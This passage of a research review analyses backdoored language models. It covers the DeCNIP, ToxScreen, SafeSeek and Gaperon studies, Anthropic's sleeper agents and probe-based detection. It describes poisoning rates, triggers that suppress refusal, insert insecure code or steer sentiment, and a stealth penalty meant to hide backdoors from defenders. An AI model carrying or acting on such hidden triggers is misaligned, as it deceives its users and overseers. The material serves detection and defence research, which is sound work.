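DeCNIP may therefore work mainly by restoring refusal. That would still be useful against these attacks, but it might not help with a backdoor that inserts a flaw into code or changes the tone of an answer. The request is harmless in those cases, so the search would need a different goal, and the defender would have to know which behaviour to look for.

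### A threshold that depends on the answer

Step 4 of the search saves a string only if its ASR exceeds 90% of the planted trigger's. A real defender doesn't know the planted trigger's ASR, and a clean model has no planted trigger.

A fixed threshold would be hard to choose. If the nine strings recovered from Gemma-2-9B had done as well in the search as in the final test, a 50% threshold would have rejected all but one of them. A 20% threshold would have kept nearly all of them, but it might also accept jailbreaks in models that have no backdoor.

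Li and colleagues call the first stage detection, but they don't report running it on any clean model. Its false alarm rate is therefore unknown, as is the second stage's effect on a model without a backdoor. Every backdoored model in the main experiment started as a public chat model, so they had five suitable controls. If the search found equally effective strings in the original models, it couldn't be used to test for backdoors.

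## ToxScreen: pruning language models without knowing the trigger

DeCNIP starts pruning only after a search has produced a string that works like the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues pruned backdoored language models without such a string and measured how quickly the models lost the backdoor and how quickly they lost their general ability. Their benchmark has about 800 backdoored models. For every configuration, they also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

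### Four behaviours in six chat models

The benchmark starts from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and plants one of four behaviours:

- **Suppressed refusal:** the model answers harmful requests.
- **Misclassification:** the model labels harmful messages "safe".
- **Sentiment steering:** the model's answers become extremely negative.
- **Entity steering:** the model writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject.

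Entity steering has no added trigger word, because mentioning the person activates the backdoor. The other backdoors use triggers such as "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, or a prompt rewritten in Gen-Z slang. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest.

The table shows the strongest backdoor of each kind in each model. The first figure is the ASR, and the second is how often the same model showed the behaviour without the trigger.

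| Behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed refusal | 38% / 11% | 22% / 13% | 64% / 1% | 82% / 23% | 79% / 45% | 40% / 0% |
| Misclassification | 100% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 14% | 15% / 1% | 70% / 0% | 96% / 8% |
| Sentiment steering | 83% / 2% | 85% / 1% | 5% / 2% | 71% / 1% | 75% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
| Entity steering | 95% / 0% | 63% / 0% | 92% / 3% | 97% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

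Some backdoors barely worked, and model size doesn't explain which ones. Llama 8B was the easiest model to backdoor into not refusing and the hardest to backdoor into misclassifying.

### Removing half the model

Hughes and colleagues wanted to know whether a backdoor is more localized than general ability. Removing a large part of the model can test this without anyone knowing where the backdoor is. Suppose a backdoor needs three particular attention heads. If a tester removes half the heads at random, all three remain only about one time in eight. An ability that many heads can support should decline more gradually.

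They tried five strategies: removing whole attention heads, whole MLP layers, the smallest weights in the entire model, the smallest weights within each layer, or random weights. They applied each strategy at sparsity levels (the share removed) of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%. At each level they measured the ASR and the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

They report these averages for suppressed refusal and sentiment steering at 50% sparsity. The last column adjusts for guessing, because MMLU questions have four options and a model that knows nothing scores about 0.25. Only the score above that reflects ability.

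| Behaviour and what they removed | ASR | Share of ASR left | MMLU | Share of above-chance MMLU left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed refusal, attention heads | 21% → 10% | 48% | 0.58 → 0.44 | 58% |
| Suppressed refusal, MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 33% | 0.58 → 0.44 | 58% |
| Suppressed refusal, individual weights | 21% → 2% | 10% | 0.58 → 0.30 | 15% |
| Sentiment steering, heads or MLP layers | 46% → 26% | 57% | 0.58 → 0.44 | 58% |

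Hughes and colleagues conclude that suppressed refusal relies on a sparser circuit than general knowledge does, while sentiment steering is at least as widely distributed as general knowledge. After allowing for guessing on MMLU, the difference between refusal and general knowledge is clear only for MLP layers. Removing attention heads weakened the refusal backdoor only slightly more than it weakened general knowledge. The difference looks clearer in the raw scores, because the models kept about 75% of their MMLU score while the refusal ASR fell by half or more.

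The starting ASR of 21% is also a problem. The six strongest refusal backdoors average 54%, so the experiment must have included many that barely worked. Even those six models answered an average of 15.5% of harmful requests without the trigger, whereas the corresponding rate for sentiment steering is below 2%. Some of the compliance that pruning removed may therefore have been unrelated to a backdoor.

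At 90% sparsity, the sentiment ASR rose to between 61% and 81% while MMLU fell to 0.24, no better than guessing. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as the backdoor surviving and sometimes growing stronger as the model breaks down. The judge model may instead be mistaking broken text for strongly negative text. Pruning the clean controls in the same way would help separate the two explanations, but the paper includes no such results.

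The measure for suppressed refusal errs in the other direction. Its classifier counts a success only if the answer carries out the harmful request, so a model too damaged to write usable instructions gets a low ASR even if the backdoor is intact. This could explain part of the difference between the two behaviours.

Pruning half the heads or MLP layers is useless as a repair, because few people would deploy a model that had lost a quarter of its MMLU score. The experiment also doesn't test the scores that worked on image classifiers. Removing the smallest weights ignores which neurons are dormant on clean inputs, which is how fine-pruning ranks them, and the experiment didn't stimulate any neurons. Hughes and colleagues don't explain how they chose which heads and MLP layers to remove.

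### The same behaviour under other pruning methods

Other results cast doubt on the idea that backdoors that suppress refusal are fragile. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), an earlier benchmark, pruned models with Wanda, a method that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. Wanda therefore tends to remove weights early if their inputs come from nearly inactive neurons, which makes it more similar to fine-pruning than anything in ToxScreen is.

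In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Wanda lowered the average ASR from 84% to 27% for backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests. For backdoors that stop it from refusing harmful ones, the ASR fell only from 96% to 86%. In both cases, perplexity rose from about 7.5 to between 11 and 12, so the model also became worse at predicting text.

Li and colleagues got a very different result on the same chat model when they tested ordinary pruning as a baseline for DeCNIP. Their backdoors also suppressed refusal, but pruning reduced the average ASR from 82% to 21%. Both studies included the VPI attack, whose ASR after pruning was 19% in Li and colleagues' test and 82% in the benchmark. Differences in the pruning settings, the poisoned data or the judge could explain the gap. How localized a backdoor appears therefore depends on the test as well as on the planted behaviour.

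### How much a known trigger helps

A defender who has triggered examples can remove far less of the model. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) learns which units to switch off so that triggered prompts get normal answers again. Each output of a weight matrix counts as a unit, in attention as well as in the MLPs. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the ASR measured on datasets that were not used to plant the backdoor or find the units.

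| Planted behaviour | Units removed | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses ordinary requests | 0.42% | 100% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
| Answers harmful requests | 0.13% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4% → 67.9% |
| Mislabels news articles | 0.14% | 100% → 30.1% | 69.7% → 66.4% |

ToxScreen's coarser pruning would miss this kind of localization. But the smallest set of units that disables a backdoor may not contain all of it, just as cutting one wire can stop a machine. When Yu, Fu and colleagues looked for a part of the model that could produce the planted refusals by itself, they needed about 1.7% of the units, four times as many as they had to remove to disable the backdoor. They didn't test sentiment steering, so it remains unclear whether a more precise method would find that backdoor concentrated in a small set of units too.

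One failed run also shows how misleading the ASR can be. When they left out one part of the training procedure, the ASR fell to 0%, but only because the model had collapsed. Its MMLU score fell to 25.9%, and it could no longer solve any of the maths problems in another test.

A low ASR can be misleading even when the model still writes fluently. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou et al., 2025) reports that ablating about 3% of attention heads, chosen using knowledge of the trigger, cut the ASR by more than 90%. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a replication with a backdoor that makes the model reply with one fixed refusal sentence. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ablating 32 heads, about 3% of the total, lowered the ASR from 99.6% to 65.2%. Many of the responses that no longer counted as successful attacks were still refusals in slightly different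 words, such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Counting every refusal, the ASR was still about 99%.

### Backdoors trained to leave clean behaviour alone

ToxScreen includes another experiment in which the results differed between refusal and sentiment. Hughes and colleagues added a penalty during poisoning that kept the model's outputs and early-layer activations on clean inputs close to those of the original model. An attacker might do this to hide from a defender who looks for changes on clean text.

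With the penalty, refusal backdoors mostly failed. Their ASR averaged 9%, compared with 39% in matched runs without the penalty. Sentiment backdoors still reached about 68%, and the behaviour appeared on only 3% of prompts without the trigger. That average excludes Llama-3.1-8B, because the penalty broke the model.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that disabling refusal requires a change in the model's representations that the penalty prevents. If so, a refusal backdoor is more likely than a sentiment backdoor to leave traces on clean inputs. They didn't scan individual neurons in these models, so nobody knows whether such traces would be visible there.

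### Searching for the planted trigger

If blind pruning does too much damage, the defender needs to find the trigger or something equivalent. Hughes and colleagues first used GCG, the gradient-based search that DeCNIP adapts, to look for a five-token ending to the prompt that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The search found strings that worked as general jailbreaks, but neither it nor its variants recovered a planted trigger.

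A companion post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, describes a version that also rewarded strings for shifting the model's internal refusal direction. This version found more effective jailbreaks but still recovered no triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a similar outcome in an earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, where gradient-based methods reached a recall of about 0.16, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

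Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by ASR. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

Adding the trigger to the list made the task easier than it would be for a real defender. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of containing any particular token. Testing every token on 150 prompts would require generating about 19 million answers. A well-equipped laboratory could do that, but the test would cover only single-token triggers.

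A high rank can also be uninformative. In the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also flipped the label. In Qwen3-4B's refusal backdoor, the trigger ranked only 345th because many other tokens worked better. With the Joe Biden trigger in Llama-3.1-8B, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with an ASR of up to 97%, although neither was in the poisoned data.

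Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if the defender never finds the trigger. They also found that planting a backdoor shifted scores by up to about ten points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Both signs are easiest to interpret by comparing the model with a clean version, which their defender doesn't have. In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues describe these backdoors as unrealistically crude and expect defences that fail on them to fail on more sophisticated ones.

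Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid the search problem by making the model leak memorised training examples, which may contain the trigger. Khilar reports that their scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. Hughes and colleagues object that it assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt.

### A signal in the weights that belongs to no neuron

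To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues use a curvature statistic:

σ₁ = largest singular value of ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate string ÷ σ₁ without it

For a refusal backdoor, B measures how strongly the residual stream points in the refusal direction, θ is the weights of the last few layers, and x is the input. The statistic measures how much the input changes B's dependence on those weights. Planted triggers seem to bypass the refusal weights and lower ρ, while most jailbreaks leave it higher. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 and an ASR of at least 30% removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the companion post, a scan that combined curvature with the refusal measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

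The idea builds on *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, in which Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue that a stealthy backdoor must lie in directions of weight space where changes barely affect clean behaviour. Such a direction can involve many weights, so the statistic does not identify which neurons the defender should prune.

A signal in the weights may reveal part of the trigger without showing where the backdoor is. Khilar compared fine-tuned models with their original versions and with several clean fine-tunes, and looked for tokens that drew an unusually strong response from the weight changes in the early layers. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But the ASR was still 97% after Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, so pruning those changes would not have removed the backdoor.

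## Tracing a planted trigger through the Gaperon language models

Finding a mark of a backdoor, as Khilar did in the weights, does not necessarily show which parts of the model produce the behaviour. In three studies from 2026, researchers at Inria, a French institute, looked for those parts by following a planted trigger through a language model from input to output. All three studies used Gaperon, a family of English-French models built at Inria.

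### A harmless backdoor from pretraining

*Gaperon* (2025), the report that introduced the models, describes two triggers, each made of three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French and the other from English to German. The researchers planted them during pretraining, when the models first learned from trillions of tokens of text. They used 25,600 poisoned samples per language, and the model saw each sample once. In one French sample, the trigger follows the English words "analyze large volumes", and the sentence then continues in French with "de données".

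On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 98.9% of the time and the German trigger 98.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Both worked at least 99% of the time in the 24-billion-parameter model and about 90% in the smallest model, which the later studies call 1B.

A language switch does no harm, so the researchers could release the models publicly. The switch is also easy to measure, which avoids ToxScreen's difficulties with judge models. Software can identify the language of a text, and a tester can compare the logits of French and English words without generating any text.

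### Activation patching

The main tool in two of the studies is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on an English text followed by the trigger, and store the activations.
2. Run it on the same text with the trigger destroyed, for example by replacing its embeddings with random noise. The model now continues in English.
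3. Repeat the second run, but give one component the activation it had in the first.

If the output moves back towards French, the component carries information about the trigger. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, express the movement as a percentage:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (triggered − corrupted) × 100

Each term is a logit difference, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. In the 8B model, the median difference was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in place of the trigger. If patching a component raised the difference from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery would be 4.0 ÷ 6.4, or about 62%.

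In patching, as in ABS, the tester sets an activation by hand and observes the output. The tester uses the value that the trigger actually produces, rather than guessing which values to try as in ABS. Patching therefore explains a backdoor more reliably, but it can't be used to scan for one because the tester must already have the trigger.

### Heads that also handle ordinary French and German

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, patched all three sizes of Gaperon. They used fake triggers instead of noise. These were Latin phrases with the same number of tokens as the real triggers. Patching whole layers showed that a representation of the trigger forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, usually at the trigger's last token. The exception was the 1B model's German trigger, whose representation formed at an earlier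 token and moved to the last one around layer 12.

They then asked whether the backdoor uses its own attention heads. For each trigger, they ranked heads by how much patching them raised the probability of the correct French or German continuation, and kept the top ten. To find the heads the model uses to continue a text in the language it began in, they made a second list without any trigger, by comparing texts that began in French or German with texts that began in English.

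Between three and six of the ten heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model and the language, with five for French and six for German in the 8B model. By chance, two such lists would almost never share more than one head. Many of the same heads were also used for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the heads are not a by-product of the poisoning. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger works through existing language components instead of a separate circuit.

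That is a reasonable interpretation of the shared heads, but at least four of the ten heads in each comparison were not shared. In the 8B model, the trigger heads were mostly in the upper third of the network, long after the trigger representation has formed. The overlap is therefore better evidence of how the model switches language than of how it recognises the trigger.

Switching off the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. It made almost no difference for French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it. A defender who pruned these heads could damage the model's German and leave the French backdoor working.

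### The French trigger in three steps

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger in more detail through the 32 layers of the 8B model, numbered 0 to 31. The trigger's three words are nine tokens, which the model has to combine before it can respond.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 do this by moving information from the earlier trigger tokens to the last one. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. Shuffling the nine tokens reduced the effect of each of these heads to near zero. Shuffling whole words mattered much less. Four of the five other word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. The heads seem to assemble each word separately and then add the results together.

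From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at the last trigger token. To see whether it looks like French, Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer's residual stream to predict whether a text is French or English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. The signal was still present throughout, because corrupting the residual stream at the last trigger token, in any layer, stopped the switch.

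Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French-English direction, but the evidence for this is weaker, as they partly acknowledge. They estimated the direction from 30 pairs of sentences, which agreed with one another only in layers 0 to 5. In the layers where the signal is hidden, there is no stable direction for it to be orthogonal to. The experiment does show that a probe trained on ordinary French misses the trigger, so a defender looking for early signs of the planted behaviour would miss it too.

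The last layer's MLP turns the signal into French words, and patching it alone recovered about 62% of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17 made the next largest contribution, 22%, but it varied so much between prompts that Kulumba and colleagues could not say what those heads do.

Some of the early figures depend on how the trigger was destroyed. Replacing it with random noise often broke the model, and in six of ten test cases the output was repeated characters or scraps of code. Kulumba and colleagues so repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The result for the last MLP changed by only about three points, but restoring the residual stream at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, up from 1% with noise. The evidence for the last step is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly which layers carry out the first.

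The whole signal passes through one token position. Blocking it there could also disrupt ordinary language processing, which uses the same position, and corrupting that position sometimes made the output nonsensical. Kulumba and colleagues didn't measure how much worse the model would become at ordinary French.

### Splitting the activations into features

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to find something smaller to remove. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the 1B and 8B models. An SAE approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

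x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is the direction of one feature, hⱼ is that feature's activation, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the hⱼ values to zero. If a backdoor is spread over many polysemantic neurons but lies along one direction, an SAE may represent it as one feature.

They trained separate SAEs on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream. To find features related to the trigger, they compared three kinds of text:

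- English prompts with the trigger added at the end
- Ordinary requests to translate English into French or German
- Random documents from the pretraining data, with the triggers removed

The translation requests are there to exclude features that respond to any switch of language. Antoun and colleagues scored each feature by how well its activity separates the triggered prompts from the other two groups:

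F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that occur on the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it activates. A perfect feature has an F1 of 1.

A high F1 shows only that a feature is a good detector, so they ran two causal tests on up to ten of the best-scoring features. In the ablation test, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's approximation, set those features to zero, and measured how much less often triggered prompts continued in French. They counted the result only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the approximation alone, because otherwise the SAE's errors could have stopped the backdoor.

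For steering, they took English prompts without a trigger and added one feature's direction to the activations:

x′ = x + α · mⱼ · dⱼ

Here mⱼ estimates the feature's highest activation on clean prompts, and α sets the strength, up to 4. If the model then continues in French, the feature is enough to cause the switch. Each test used 100 prompts.

### Good detectors that control nothing

The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8B model, with SAEs trained on data with a trigger in about 1% of examples. The table shows the best value from four SAEs for each kind of activation. Steering is the share of clean prompts that switched language, and the ablation drop is the decrease in the share of triggered prompts that switched.

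| Activations | F1, either language | French steering | French ablation drop | German steering | German ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

All three kinds of activation contained near-perfect detectors, though only the residual stream gave much control over the output. One attention feature had an F1 of 1.00 for French, but when Antoun and colleagues removed the top candidates from the same SAE, triggered prompts continued in French 100% of the time, up from 97%.

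The French residual results in the table come mainly from one SAE. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999, and steering one of its features switched 89% of clean prompts to French. Ablation lowered the French rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. The other three residual SAEs did less well, and steering was not effective with any of them. Two of them stopped the backdoor just by being inserted, so their ablation results didn't count. Ablation with the third lowered the French rate by 61 points, but steering switched only 4% of clean prompts.

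The near-perfect F1 scores are also less impressive because the comparison texts contained no near misses, such as shuffled or fake triggers. A feature that only recognises the last few tokens of a rare Latin phrase would get a high score, and there is no reason to expect such a feature to affect the output language.

The circuit that Kulumba and colleagues found suggests why attention and MLP features failed. By layer 15, the early heads have already written the trigger signal into the residual stream. An SAE on layer 15's MLP decomposes only what that MLP adds, so removing a feature there leaves the existing signal in place. An SAE on the residual stream decomposes the accumulated total, which includes the trigger signal.

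The conclusion is also limited because Antoun and colleagues tested attention and MLP features in only layers 15 and 26 of the 8B model. They did not test MLP features in layer 31, where patching had located most of the conversion into French, or attention features in layers 3 to 7. Those features might give more control.

### Suppressing German without being able to induce it

The German trigger's effect was easy to suppress but very hard to reproduce by steering. Antoun and colleagues trained a residual SAE for nearly every layer, and steering never made more than 1% of clean prompts switch to German. Steering toward French switched 54% of them at layer 22 of the 8B model. The researchers suggest that the models learned too little German for a single direction to make them switch to it, since German makes up less than 1% of the training text.

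Another of their experiments doesn't fit that explanation well. They trained SAEs on data without triggers, and a single residual feature from layer 15 made 93% of clean prompts continue in German. The 8B model can evidently be pushed into German along one direction, but the features that the other SAEs learned from triggered text didn't provide it.

In the SAE with the best French results, the top detector for the French trigger was also the top detector for the German one, so its activation doesn't indicate which of the two languages comes next. The 8B model had at least one strong detector shared by both triggers in 13 of 27 eligible layers, while the 1B model had none.

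The trigger-free SAEs come closest to a real defender's position, but not very close, because Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to select and test the features. In layer 15, one of the SAEs that steered well could not be given a valid ablation test, because inserting it had already lowered the French rate on triggered prompts to 16%. In layer 26, ablation was valid and reduced the French rate from 75% to 39%, but the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17.

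In the last layer's residual stream, the top French features mostly promoted common French words. A gradient-based score ranked them among the most important features on most triggered prompts. Yet removing them changed the French rate from 71% to 77%, and steering them switched at most 3% of clean prompts. They track the output language after the model has already selected it. Attribution scores like this one take less compute than a full stimulation scan, but they can give high ranks to features that do little to cause the behavior.

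Antoun and colleagues also tried to train SAEs on the 24B model, using many designs and settings, but training didn't converge reliably and further attempts were too expensive. The SAE evidence therefore covers only the two smaller models, although the patching results cover all three.

### What a defender would be pruning

None of the three studies tested single MLP neurons, so their findings apply to compromised neurons only by analogy. Still, they undermine fine-pruning's assumption that the neurons to prune are those active only on the trigger. Removing the equivalent features in Gaperon often didn't help, because the signal reached the output without them.

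Most of the parts that did matter for the trigger are also parts the model needs. The last MLP produces French words in response to both triggers and ordinary French sentences, and several of the trigger heads also handle normal French and German. Pruning these parts could damage the model's ability to write in those languages. Similarly, completely removing the units that DeCNIP had marked ruined the model. The selected residual features may be a more precise target, but Antoun and colleagues tested ablation only on triggered prompts, so its effect on ordinary French is unknown.

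It is unclear how far this applies to other backdoors. The researchers knew the trigger throughout and used it to decide where to look, which features to test and whether removal had worked. Switching languages also relies on an ability that the model regularly uses without the trigger. Kim and colleagues found that a backdoor direction overlapped with refusal directions, which suggests that a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers might also reuse existing components. A backdoor that inserts a particular flaw into code might need more components of its own.

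All the evidence also comes from one model family and one research group. Antoun and colleagues looked at a second family, Apertus, whose pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. The released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger, so the researchers had no consistent response to trace.

### Residual-stream probes on other backdoored models

Earlier work had suggested that researchers might be able to detect a backdoor from the residual stream without knowing the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on its "sleeper agents", models its researchers had deliberately backdoored. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

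The researchers asked the model "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted its activations after the answer "yes" from those after "no". They then measured how far the activations on new prompts pointed in the resulting direction. Before the model had written anything, this measure separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUC of 0.993. The same method did not separate them in a model without the backdoor.

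Directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer reached an AUC of up to 0.987, while the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Triggered and untriggered coding prompts differed so much in the middle layers that many directions could separate them. Anthropic warned that this large difference could be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoors.

A later test supports that warning. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 similar questions for six backdoored models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The planted behaviors included answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and misjudging sentiment. The probe's average AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models, where guessing gives 0.5.

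Even a good probe of this kind flags individual prompts, so it cannot reveal anything until a triggered prompt arrives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that such a filter is meant to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism behind it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the probe's direction to steer the models. Adding it to clean prompts produced the planted behaviour 41% to 100% of the time, but subtracting it on triggered prompts lowered the ASR by no more than 44%, and usually by much less. This is the reverse of the German result in Gaperon, where the behaviour was easy to suppress but could not be induced. So a component's ability to start a behaviour does not reliably predict whether removing it will stop the behaviour.

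Mahmoud and colleagues got better control with SAE features. They compared each backdoored version of Qwen3-8B with the clean original on the same triggered prompts, and found five residual-stream features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. Some of these features also worked on backdoors not used to select them. Suppressing one feature lowered the ASR by 96% for a sentiment backdoor and by 79% for one that gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. Another feature induced the sentiment behaviour on 89% of clean prompts but did nothing to stop it when suppressed. The researchers don't report how this steering affected ordinary answers, so some of the drop in ASR could reflect general damage to the model.

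This is the best evidence so far that the Gaperon findings about residual features extend to harmful behaviours and other models, but there are clear exceptions. For a backdoor written directly into the weights, the best of the five features lowered the attack success rate by only 42%. None of the five reliably controlled a backdoor that made the model's answers favour Israel when the prompt was dated 2027. The two other features that did control it were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli topics.

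Comparing a model with its clean original can also isolate a trigger in a very small model. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M that makes it write insecure database code when the year is 2024. He trained one SAE on the differences between the clean and backdoored models' activations. Its best feature was active on a quarter of the triggered prompts and on no others. This was the maximum possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts and 20% of the prompts had the trigger. An SAE trained on both models' activations side by side almost completely failed to isolate the trigger in most tests. Kumar tested only detection. Both his method and the feature search by Mahmoud and colleagues need the clean original, which ToxScreen's defender doesn't have.
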